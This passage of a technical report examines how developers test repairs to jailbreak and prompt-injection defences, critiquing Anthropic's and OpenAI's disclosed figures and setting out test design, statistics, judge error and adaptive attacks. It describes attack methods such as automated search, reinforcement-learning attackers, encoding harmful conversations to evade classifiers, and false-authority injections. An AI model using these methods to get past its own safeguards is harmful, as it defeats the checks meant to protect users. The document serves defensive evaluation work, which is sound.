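Anthropic says the new classifier blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases. It doesn't say what counts as a case, how many it tested, how many times it tried each one or how it judged the answers. It also gives no success rate from before the fix and doesn't mention variants of the technique.

The cases could be Amazon's own prompts run repeatedly, the same instructions applied to many codebases, or new prompts based on the same idea. Only the new prompts would be good evidence of how well the classifier handles variants in wording. The number of cases also matters. If the classifier blocked all of 100 independent cases, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, and even a 1% failure rate can matter to an attacker who has many tries.

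The fix may block more attacks than Anthropic claims. The company says the classifier targets the behaviour in the report and flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A filter that matched only Amazon's wording would probably not do that. But the extra false positives could also mean that the classifier responds to common features of coding requests, which an attacker could avoid. Testing variants not used in training would help distinguish the two explanations, but Anthropic reports no such test.

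Some over-blocking was likely because the attack closely resembles legitimate work. Anthropic says it doesn't want to block uses such as debugging and repairing simple flaws, but it does want to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. A classifier often can't tell from a request to fix some code how serious the flaws are or who owns the code. Anthropic admits that false positives rose but gives no figure, so outsiders can't judge whether the repair justified the added disruption to programmers.

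When the classifier blocks Fable 5 from answering, the user may still get much the same help from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, unless that model's own safeguards intervene. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could produce the same results, which fits Anthropic's view that the technique was a minor problem. The 99% figure measures how often the classifier stops Fable 5 from answering, which could be very different from how often the user fails to get an answer.

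Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic doesn't describe the methods or results, or say whether the researchers tried Amazon's technique or any variant of it. CAISI's assessment also covers the old safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had already bypassed, so it can't show that the repair made a difference. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon but doesn't say that Amazon's researchers attacked the new version.

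The government's decision to lift the controls adds little evidence about the classifier. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented. Bove (2026) reports that he also spoke of ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Officials could have reached those judgements for many reasons besides the classifier's performance. News coverage doesn't independently confirm the 99% figure either. For example, Poireault (2026) attributes it to Anthropic in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

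### What developers leave out

The table compares what OpenAI and Anthropic disclose about four sets of repairs.

| Attack repaired | Result after repair | Success rate before repair | Test of new variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6: best automated jailbreak | 0% success | 10.0% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6: UK institute's jailbreaks | OpenAI worked to mitigate them; no rate given | Not reported | No result reported; institute expects similar jailbreaks |
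| GPT-5.6: private testers' findings | All mitigated; no rate given | Not reported | Not reported |
| Fable 5: Amazon's technique | Over 99% blocked | Not reported | Not reported |

Claims about newer models are often broader. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and on internal and external testing and repair. Anthropic says in its Fable 5.1 system card that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Both statements could be true even if some earlier repairs had blocked only the reported attack configuration.

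*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research organisation Simula, found that outsiders also can't reproduce several of the models' strongest benchmark results. Some depend on internal test frameworks or very large computing budgets. Simula notes that this is common among leading developers, and that Anthropic discloses more about model comparisons than OpenAI or Google.

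Developers have a good reason not to publish attack prompts that work, but they could still report the number of prompts they tested, the number of tries, the judge's error rate and whether they included new variants. These details would help readers assess a repair and be of very little use to an attacker.

Government testers could check repairs without publishing the prompts. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process to reproduce each reported attack "and its variants" and test them on models across the industry. Anthropic has promised to share new safeguards with the government for independent testing, but it has not promised to publish the results.

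## Designing a test that covers the family

A developer can turn a retest of one prompt into a test of the family in six steps. The first two have to come before the patch, because a variant that was used to develop the patch can't show how well the patch works on unfamiliar ones.

### 1. List the settings

The tester writes down each setting of the attack and the values to test. The bijection grid had 36 configurations, and testing each one with three kinds of symbol and four languages would raise that to 432. If this is too many, 36 well-chosen configurations can include every pair of values at least once, though they could miss an attack that needs three particular values together.

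Maple and colleagues accept that nobody can test every configuration of a method like PAIR, and they ask researchers to state which ones they tested. Someone testing a repair should also say what they didn't test, such as other attacker models, longer conversations or combinations with a second attack, because the result doesn't show whether the repair works in those cases.

### 2. Set aside whole values before building the patch

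A held-out variant should use a template, encoding or other setting value that appears nowhere in the patch's training examples. Splitting generated prompts at random doesn't ensure this. If all three PAIR templates appear in both the training and test sets, the test only measures whether the patch works on templates it was trained on.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured a similar effect with classifiers trained on 18 public datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. The measure was AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and 0.912 when Fomin left the test dataset out of training. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

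Prompts from one dataset tend to share a format, and a separate classifier could name a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the gap, since removing the ones identified barely changed the result. The datasets also aren't different settings of one attack, so the drop may not be the same size for a patch. But the results are good evidence that testing a filter on near-copies of its training data makes it look better than it is. Near-copies include paraphrases, changes in capitalization and the same template with a new request, which are worth testing but don't count as held out.

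The attack must also have worked at the held-out value before the patch. On Qwen, four of the six rows of the bijection grid had a success rate of zero before the patch, so holding one of them out would not show whether the patch works. On Mistral, the row with 18 unchanged letters unlocked 42% of requests. Holding out that row and the column with one worked example would leave 25 configurations for building the patch and 11 for testing it. For a numerical setting, a value beyond the training range is usually a harder test than one in the middle.

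Some defences generalise to attacks they were not trained on. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes one that rejected 96.4% of attacks on average after training only on plain harmful requests. Adding human-written jailbreaks and computed strings to the training data raised this only to 96.6%. The choice of training attacks mattered more in *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025), where training on ReNeLLM and CodeAttack protected well against unseen attacks, while training on PAIR and FlipAttack helped less.

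A single held-out value can therefore make the patch look better or worse than it is. If the patch is a small filter that trains in minutes, the developer can leave out each value in turn, build a trial patch from the rest and test it on the missing value. The final patch can then use every value, and the trials indicate how well patches built this way handle a new one. Retraining a large model once per value takes too much compute, so the developer has to rely on one or two held-out values. Once someone changes the patch in response to a held-out result, that value has become training data and the next test needs a new one.

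### 3. Run the same grid before and after

Both runs need the same requests, judge and number of tries. Otherwise a change in the number of tries could look like an effect of the patch. Luo and Han divided a fixed number of tries among each method's variants, so a method with more variants got fewer repeats of each.

The tester can also send the same prompts to every defence. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a test that does this with one bank of altered prompts for each request, so differences in the results can't come from some defences happening to get easier prompts. But saved prompts suit the system they were written for, so the tester should also run an attack like PAIR from scratch on the patched system.

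#### How many tries each configuration needs

If a configuration succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance of no success in n tries is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Tries per configuration, all failures | 95% upper limit on success rate | Tries for 36 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 360 |
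| 30 | 9.5% | 1,080 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3,600 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,800 |

Ten failures in a row are therefore compatible with an attack that works a quarter of the time. Some software hides this uncertainty. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the bootstrap, which estimates a range by resampling the observed results, gives 0% to 0% for a cell with no successes, even though the exact upper limit in that case was 3.6%.

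If each of the 36 configurations fails in all 300 attempts, the 1% limit covers the whole grid with the same 95% confidence, because any configuration with a true success rate above 1% would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no successes. The tester can't claim that confidence after seeing some configurations succeed and picking out the ones that didn't. If every configuration had a true success rate of 1%, one or two of the 36 would probably show no successes by luck.

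#### When tries are not independent

By the earlier formula, an attack that succeeds on 1% of tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries.

That calculation assumes that every request has the same 1% chance. If instead one request in 100 always succeeds and the others never do, the average is still 1%, but 100 tries per request would unlock only 1% of requests instead of 63%. The tester needs the results for each request to tell which case is closer to the truth.

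This also affects the upper limits. If the 300 tries are 100 requests tried three times each, and each request either always succeeds or never does, the repeats add no information. The limit on the share of vulnerable requests is then 3%, not 1%. Testing more requests is usually better than repeating the same ones, unless the tester wants to know what a persistent attacker could do with a particular request.

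Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict what persistence would achieve. They assume that success rates vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. The share of requests still locked then shrinks roughly as a power of the number of tries:

locked after N tries ≈ locked after n tries × (n/N)^α

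The tester estimates α from the number of successes on each request. If an attack has not succeeded on 20% of requests after 100 tries and α is 0.4, it will still not have succeeded on about 8% after 1,000. Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Simply applying each request's observed success rate was off by 12 points, largely because this method treats a request with no success in 100 tries as one that can never succeed. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of tries. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini was weaker than another on a single try but stronger by the fifteenth.

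The prediction may be less reliable for a patched model. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports that a single Beta curve didn't fit its data, because some requests succeeded on nearly every try and many others never succeeded in 100 tries. Its analysis adds a group of requests with a success rate of exactly zero. A good patch might create many such requests, and the simpler formula would wrongly predict that they all eventually succeed.

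Tries can also fail to be independent for more mundane reasons. A model set to choose the most likely word each time gives nearly the same answer to a repeated prompt, so 100 tries may provide little more information than one. Later rounds of PAIR depend on earlier ones, so a complete run should count as one try. If the product suspends accounts after several blocked requests, later tries may never reach the model.

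#### Spending a limited budget

Suppose the tester can afford 3,600 tries, a third of the 10,800 needed for the 1% limit. Spreading them evenly gives 100 per configuration and a limit of 3% wherever nothing succeeds. A staged plan can learn more about the places that matter:

- Coarse sweep: 30 tries on each of the 36 configurations, for 1,080 in total.
- Follow-up: 150 more tries on the reported configuration, its neighbours in the grid and every configuration that succeeded at least once. If there are 12 of these, this takes 1,800.
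- Confirmation: 360 fresh tries on each of the two configurations with the highest success rates, for the last 720.

The sweep has a 96% chance of detecting a configuration that works 10% of the time, but only a 26% chance of detecting one that works 1% of the time. On the bijection grid for the unpatched Llama model, 12 configurations succeeded between 1% and 17% of the time. If tries were independent, the sweep would detect about 10 of them on average.

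This plan gives weaker evidence about the 24 configurations that get only the sweep, where the limit stays at 9.5%. That is a serious drawback if the patch is too narrow, because the attacks that still work may be very different from the reported one. The sweep should therefore include every held-out value, and the tester could move some of the follow-up tries to those values.

Automated methods for dividing up tries need the same caution. *Successive halving*, which *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) adapts for comparing software agents, repeatedly drops the weakest candidates and gives the rest more tries. In a patch test, a few failures could eliminate a configuration that works 1% of the time. *RedTWIZ* (2025) compares an even rotation of attack strategies with rules that favour strategies that have succeeded or had few tries. One of its four planners gave a strategy only 7 tries and recorded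 a 57% success rate, while the other three gave it 27 to 36 tries and recorded 81% to 83%.

The confirmation stage is necessary because chance has usually inflated the measured success rate of the configuration that looks worst. Suppose all 36 configurations have a true success rate of 3%. After 30 tries each, there is an 89% chance that at least one will have three or more successes, a rate of at least 10%. Reporting that rate would make the patch look more than three times as weak as it is. Fresh tries on the chosen configuration avoid this bias, as long as the tester doesn't include the old tries in the new rate. The successes from the search are still real, so any request they unlocked still counts towards residual coverage.

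Choosing a patch by its test score can also make it look more effective than it is. If a developer tests five candidate patches on the same grid and releases the one with the lowest ASR, that low score is probably partly luck, so the chosen patch needs fresh tries too.

#### Errors by the judge

Even with enough tries, the judge limits how precise the result can be. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation for a single try per request:

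measured ASR = TPR × true ASR + FPR × (1 − true ASR)

TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags. Gao's results imply a TPR of about 97% and an FPR of about 16% for the HarmBench judge. If a patch cut the true ASR from 60% to 5%, the ASR measured with this judge would fall from 65% to 20%.

Gao suggests multiplying the measured ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. For the HarmBench judge this was 83.5%, which would turn the 20% into 17%, still far above the true 5%. The correction fails because precision falls as harmful answers become rarer. Of the answers flagged after this patch, only about a quarter would be harmful. Solving the equation for the true ASR works better:

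true ASR = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives the right answer only if the two error rates are right for the system being tested, and a patch can change them. Chouldechova and colleagues mention that judges often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful. In their worked example, a judge is 80% accurate on two systems that both have a true ASR of 50%, but its labels give an ASR of 46% for one and 60% for the other. The developer should therefore have people label a sample of answers from before the patch and another from after.

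Recent results for judges are worse than Gao's. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) had people label 6,642 answers that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, and the people found only 1,437 of them harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did little better than chance. Averaging the judges' scores didn't solve the problem, because the judges were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong.

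The coin-flip comparison exaggerates how often judges fail on ordinary output. One judge had already flagged every answer in the study, so the sample mostly lacked the plain refusals that judges handle easily. Judges should make far fewer errors on a patched model that refuses clearly. But the study is strong evidence against trusting a single flagged answer, and Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several for each request instead of stopping at the first.

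Judges can also give different verdicts on the same answer. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, found that requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered ASR by 12 to 24 points. When they set the judge's temperature (the randomness of its output) to zero, the verdicts stopped varying and the drop disappeared. A temperature of zero is the better remedy for a patch test, because requiring ten harmful verdicts removes false alarms but could also discard borderline answers that are harmful, making the patch look more effective than it is.

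The judge should also be one that wasn't used to make the patch. When Gao used the HarmBench judge's weights to search for text that would cause it to make errors, the judge labeled 21 of 30 clearly harmful answers as safe. A model trained to score well with a judge could learn to cause similar errors.

A successful patch should leave few flagged answers, so people can read them all. They should also read a random sample of the unflagged answers, continuing past any opening refusal, because such refusals misled one of Gao's annotators in two cases. If they find nothing harmful in 300 unflagged answers, up to 1% of the rest could still be harmful, which is about 108 answers in a test with 10,800.

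### 4. Report the worst configuration, the mean and the coverage

A low average can hide a complete failure on one configuration. If one of 36 configurations always succeeds and the others never do, the mean ASR is 1/36, or 2.8%. The table shows three possible results with that mean for a patched system tested on 360 requests.

| Result after the patch | Worst ASR | Mean ASR | Residual coverage |
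|---|---|---|---|
| One configuration unlocks every request | 100% | 2.8% | 100% |
| Each configuration unlocks 10 different requests | 2.8% | 2.8% | 100% |
| All configurations unlock the same 10 requests | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

In the first case, the developer has missed one configuration and may be able to block it with one more repair. The second case is harder to fix, because every configuration still works occasionally and an attacker who tries them all can get any request answered. The third suggests that the problem lies in ten particular requests.

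The report should give UC measured before the patch next to residual coverage measured after it, with separate figures for the held-out configurations. Like UC, residual coverage is a lower bound for the family, and it should be reported with the number of tries used to measure it.

### 5. Measure over-blocking on requests that resemble the attack

The tester needs harmless prompts like those in *PatchBench*, made by putting innocent questions into the attack's template or code. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that one detector flagged 78% of harmless prompts inside a jailbreak template. After its developers added such prompts to the training data as harmless examples, the rate fell to zero, and the detector still caught every harmful prompt in the test.

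Harmless requests that contain alarming words need a separate check. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes two defences that refused less than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, their refusal rates were 8 and 16 percentage points higher than the undefended model's 12%. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses a similar set for prompt injection, NotInject, which consists of harmless prompts that contain typical attack words.

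A judge designed to detect harmful answers is the wrong tool for measuring refusals of harmless requests. *DoubtProbe* (2026) gives its judge separate instructions for these requests, which count a response as a refusal only if it withholds the help, so a cautious but useful response still counts as an answer.

The tester also needs ordinary traffic, particularly to set a filter's threshold. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested a detector called MTK, which compares the model's internal state for each prompt with its states for a bank of reference prompts. They set the threshold to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in a curated collection. At the same threshold, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of prompts from real users, depending on the model.

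Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought the false positive rate back to about 5%, but on Llama-2 the average detection rate across twelve kinds of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. For one attack on that model, detection rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. Developers therefore have to measure over-blocking and attack success at the same threshold, the one they will release. Otherwise they could report the detection rate of a strict filter with the false positive rate of a lenient one.

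### 6. Rerun earlier attacks

A patch for one attack can weaken the defence against others. Tehabsim and colleagues showed this by replacing 200 of the 800 malicious prompts in MTK's reference bank with examples of SAA, an attack that combines a template with a computed string. They reset the threshold each time and compared the results with a control in which they swapped in ordinary malicious prompts.

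| Model | SAA detected: original bank | SAA detected: with SAA examples | Other attacks detected: original bank | Other attacks detected: control | Other attacks detected: with SAA examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, retesting only SAA would have shown a perfect repair, even though detection of the other eleven attacks fell by about 6 or 7 points. On Mistral, the change made everything worse, including detection of SAA. MTK relies on its reference examples more directly than most filters do, so other filters may react less strongly, but the developer can find out only by testing.

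After each repair, the developer should therefore add the attack to a permanent collection, in several configurations and not just as the reported prompt. As the collection grows, they may have to choose which attacks to run first. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies how to order a fixed library of attacks when tries are limited, using past success rates and, in some versions, new results as they arrive. The developer should use success rates from before each attack was patched, because recent rates would put the patched attacks last, even though a new patch might have reopened them.

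## Testing with attackers who adapt to the patch

A fixed grid contains only attacks that the tester listed before seeing the patch, but a real attacker can experiment on the patched system. If a filter blocks the reported template, the attacker can vary the prompt to find out which feature triggers the filter, then build an attack without that feature. The new attack may use a setting that the tester didn't think to list.

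Rerunning PAIR from scratch on the patched system is a partly adaptive test, because PAIR rewrites its prompts after each failure. But its instructions stay the same whatever the patch is. A properly adaptive attacker starts from how the patch works and where it is likely to fail, like the AI agents that read each software repair before attacking it.

### A rule from image classifiers

The rule that defences must face adaptive attackers comes from research on programs that label images. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make the program mislabel it. Attackers usually find these alterations by computing gradients, which show how each pixel affects the program's error. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied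 on making the gradients useless, which left the adversarial examples in place. They got past six of the seven completely and one partly by approximating the missing gradients and using similar techniques. They define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, by someone who knows how it works. If the defence changes afterwards, it must be tested with a new attack.

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all thirteen that they studied in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Developers had often reused an attack that had beaten an older defence, without adjusting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can automate adaptive attacks was a little too strong. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that assembles an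 attack for each defence, and it clearly beat the best standard tool on 10 of 24 defences.

### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied the rule to 12 defences for language models. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

They tested only two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks, and the other ten against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text, such as an email or web page, that the model reads while working for someone else. The two problems are similar enough for the lesson about testing to carry over, but the percentages may not.

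Each automated attack repeats a loop: propose some prompts, score them against the defended system, keep the best and use them to propose more. The researchers chose the version most likely to work on each defence:

- The gradient attack calculates which words or pieces of words to replace. They used it only on RPO.
- The reinforcement learning attack gives an attacker model five rounds to improve a prompt, in 32 separate sessions per request. Training then adjusts the attacker model towards whatever scored best. The model also received the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence.
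- The search attack asks Gemini 2.5 Pro to write new prompts based on earlier attempts and their scores. It keeps a pool of strong but varied prompts and gives up after 800 queries.

The table compares fixed attacks with adaptive ones for five of the defences. The last two rows are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text for the model | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
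| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Filters the input | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Reruns the model on a dummy task and looks for the same actions | 0% | 89% |

Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, and 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimised instruction to the prompt. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), another team also achieved a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers by making three changes to the attack its developers had tested it with. The developers had chosen the right kind of attack but hadn't tuned it well enough.

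Some of these contrasts are less dramatic than they look. With Spotlighting, 1% of fixed attacks succeeded on a model already trained with MetaSecAlign, but only 5% succeeded on that model without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded 30% of the time without Spotlighting and 28% with it, so Spotlighting gave almost no benefit even against the fixed attack.

The gap in success rate between fixed and adaptive attacks can also be smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the highest success rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on one small model, and by 11.5 points on another.

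### Broken does not mean useless

The best way to judge a patch is to compare the results of the same adaptive attack with and without the defence. Nasr and colleagues give these figures for the search attack. Query counts are the median number before the first success, and the last column is the share of ordinary tasks the system still completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: success | Gemini 2.5 Pro: queries | GPT-5 Mini: success | GPT-5 Mini: queries | Gemini 2.5 Pro: ordinary tasks |
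|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 | 39% |
| MELON | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 | 39% |

Of the defences tested on Gemini, PIGuard slowed the attacker most, but the system then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Spotlighting had no useful effect on Gemini, but it cut the attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. That seems to conflict with the paper's statement that prompting defences add no robustness. The researchers ran the search once per scenario and say its results vary a lot between runs, so part of the difference could be luck. They also expect that an attacker with a larger budget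 would succeed against GPT-5 Mini.

The query counts exclude scenarios in which the search never succeeded, so they understate how much work the better defences made for the attacker. Even so, a median of 46 queries is very few for an attacker using a script.

### People attacking the same defences

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants typed a prompt injection, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again. Nobody told them that a defence might be present, so they could adapt to the agent's behaviour but not to the defence's design. They still beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

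The contest and the search attack shared 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one contestant succeeded in each. This comparison favours the contestants, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search had one run. Only three contestants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

The contest therefore shows that many people with different ideas find attacks that one automated run misses, not that a typical person is a better attacker than a program. Using several different programs also seems to uncover more attacks. In the *Adaptive Adversaries* benchmark, described below, three attacker models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, though they made three times as many attempts.

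When a developer runs such a contest on a patched system, the share of submissions that succeed can be a misleading measure of the patch. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target, 9.3% of submissions worked without PromptGuard and 23.8% worked with it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The contest paid for the shortest successful prompt, so people who had found one probably kept submitting shorter versions, which would raise the share. Better measures would be the number of people who succeeded and the number of attempts each needed before their first success.

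Anthropic gave government testers far more information than these contestants had: its safeguard designs, lists of known weaknesses, direct access to classifier scores, and versions of its models from completely unprotected to fully protected. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to one layer of protection after another, which also shows which layer stops it. One of their universal jailbreaks hid harmful conversations from the classifiers by encoding them. Anthropic says it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness instead of patching that one exploit. A fix for the whole class is the most useful result an adaptive test can have, but Anthropic doesn't report how often attacks of this class succeeded before and after the change.

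### What attackers learn between attempts

An adaptive attacker makes several attempts and learns from them. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, separated the effect of extra attempts from the effect of learning. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios in which a model does a job such as reviewing code or drafting support replies, and an attacker model tries to make it leak a secret or make a wrong decision. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and keeps a memory of all of them, while the defending model starts each round as if it were a new conversation.

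Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests.

| Defending model | Success in round 1 | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues gave slightly higher figures, 8.3% to 19.0%, in their ICML 2026 abstract. Success was still rising at round 15, so these are not upper limits.

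In a smaller experiment on three scenarios, two kinds of attacker had the same limit of 15 attempts. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, and attackers who could not see them won none. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful, because the model approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but 11 against 0 is still a large difference. In these scenarios, most of the gain came from learning from earlier attempts, so a retest that repeats each prompt many times would miss it.

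Jain and colleagues also tested something very close to a patch. They added one paragraph to the defending model's instructions, telling it to trust the main part of its input over later additions that contradict it. They then let a Claude Opus 4.6 attacker loose on six scenarios, with and without the paragraph. Overall, successes fell from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270. The effect depended heavily on the kind of attack:

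| Attack | Successes before | Successes after |
|---|---|---|
| False authority in a paper review | 13 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| False authority in a game shop | 10 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Instructions hidden in meeting notes | 30 of 45 | 23 of 45 |
| Leaking an earlier user's secret | 18 of 45 | 18 of 45 |

The paragraph seems to fix false authority well, at least against this attacker, but it doesn't seem to fix leaked secrets at all. The overall drop of about a third is therefore a poor summary of either case.

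Finally, they replayed 62 successful attack sequences, three times each, against the same unpatched models the attacks had originally worked on. Only 67% of the replays worked, under a somewhat stricter test of success. A single replay after a patch would therefore have about a one in three chance of failing even if the patch did nothing. Against the other models, 12% of the replays worked. To learn how well a patched system resists attack, a tester has to attack that system, because prompts that worked on a different one are a poor substitute.

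### Are these attackers too strong?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computation it takes to beat. Athalye and colleagues similarly argue that slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make a defence more robust.

That argument is right for a model that attackers can run on their own computers, but weaker for a model behind a company's website, where each attempt could get the attacker's account closed. The search attack on filters also relied on unrealistic feedback. It was given the filter's confidence score, whereas an ordinary user usually learns only that the request was blocked. A developer shouldn't read the 90% figures as forecasts of what such users would achieve.

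Hiding the design of the patch probably helps less than limiting the number of attempts. On one Llama model, the search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

It makes sense to test first with more access than ordinary users have, then check whether the successful attacks also work from an ordinary account. Starting with the ordinary account saves effort but may miss attacks that a patient outsider would eventually find.

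A developer can also measure how much more expensive the patch has made the attack. *TRACE* (2026) defines the cost per success as:

cost per success = average attempts spent per request / ASR

Suppose an attacker spends 10 attempts per request before the patch and succeeds on 80% of requests, which is 12.5 attempts per success. If the attacker spends 40 attempts per request after the patch and succeeds on 20%, each success takes 200 attempts, or 16 times as many. This ratio is an average, so it may not hold for an attacker who wants the answer to one particular request. Finding an attack that works reliably also takes more effort than succeeding once. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore estimates the dollars an attacker would spend on screening candidate attacks cheaply and then confirming that one works across most requests in a subject.

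### When the attack fails

Although a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, a failed one may only mean that the attack was bad. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, used a published adaptive attack that learns from a score. For most combinations of model and defence, the score stayed at zero throughout, so the attack had nothing to learn from. The paper states that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims protection only against fixed attacks.

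A confidence interval for an attacker's success rate applies only to the attacker tested, not to a stronger one. Jain and colleagues' attackers without memory won none of 36 contests, which put the upper limit of the 95% interval for their success rate at 9.6%. Attackers with memory won 36% of contests on the same scenarios.

Several checks make a failed attack more informative. As with a replay, the tester should first confirm that the attack works on the unpatched system. Success should also rise, or at least not fall, as the attack budget grows. If the patch is a filter, the tester can check whether the attack lowers the filter's score even when it doesn't get through. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that attacks very often fail because someone applied them incorrectly, and recommends asking why the defence would stop the attack before believing that it does.

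The fixed test should also be kept alongside the adaptive one, because a real attacker would use whichever attack worked. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections for each defence, the adaptive attack sometimes did worse than the fixed attack, partly because the benchmark's rules forbid the adaptive attack from reusing known injections.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that evolved its strategy over hundreds of rounds against nine set-ups protecting secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The exception was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, which leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The program could look for the secret because it was a known piece of text. Few jailbreak patches can do the same, because harmful advice can take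 any number of forms.

Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any outside text, because most of the study's attacks couldn't have worked against such systems. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that these systems still lack a standard, independent adaptive test, so their results are promising but less well established.

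### What to record

"We attacked the patched system and found nothing" could describe an afternoon's work or a month's. *Fair ASR* (2026) notes that many published comparisons leave each attack with its original search settings, so the budgets differ. To make a result usable, the tester should record:

- Access: whether the attacker saw only answers, or also filter verdicts, scores, the model's reasoning or its internal numbers, and which safeguards were on.
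- Queries: how many prompts went to the patched system, in how many separate searches, and how many calls the attack made to other models.
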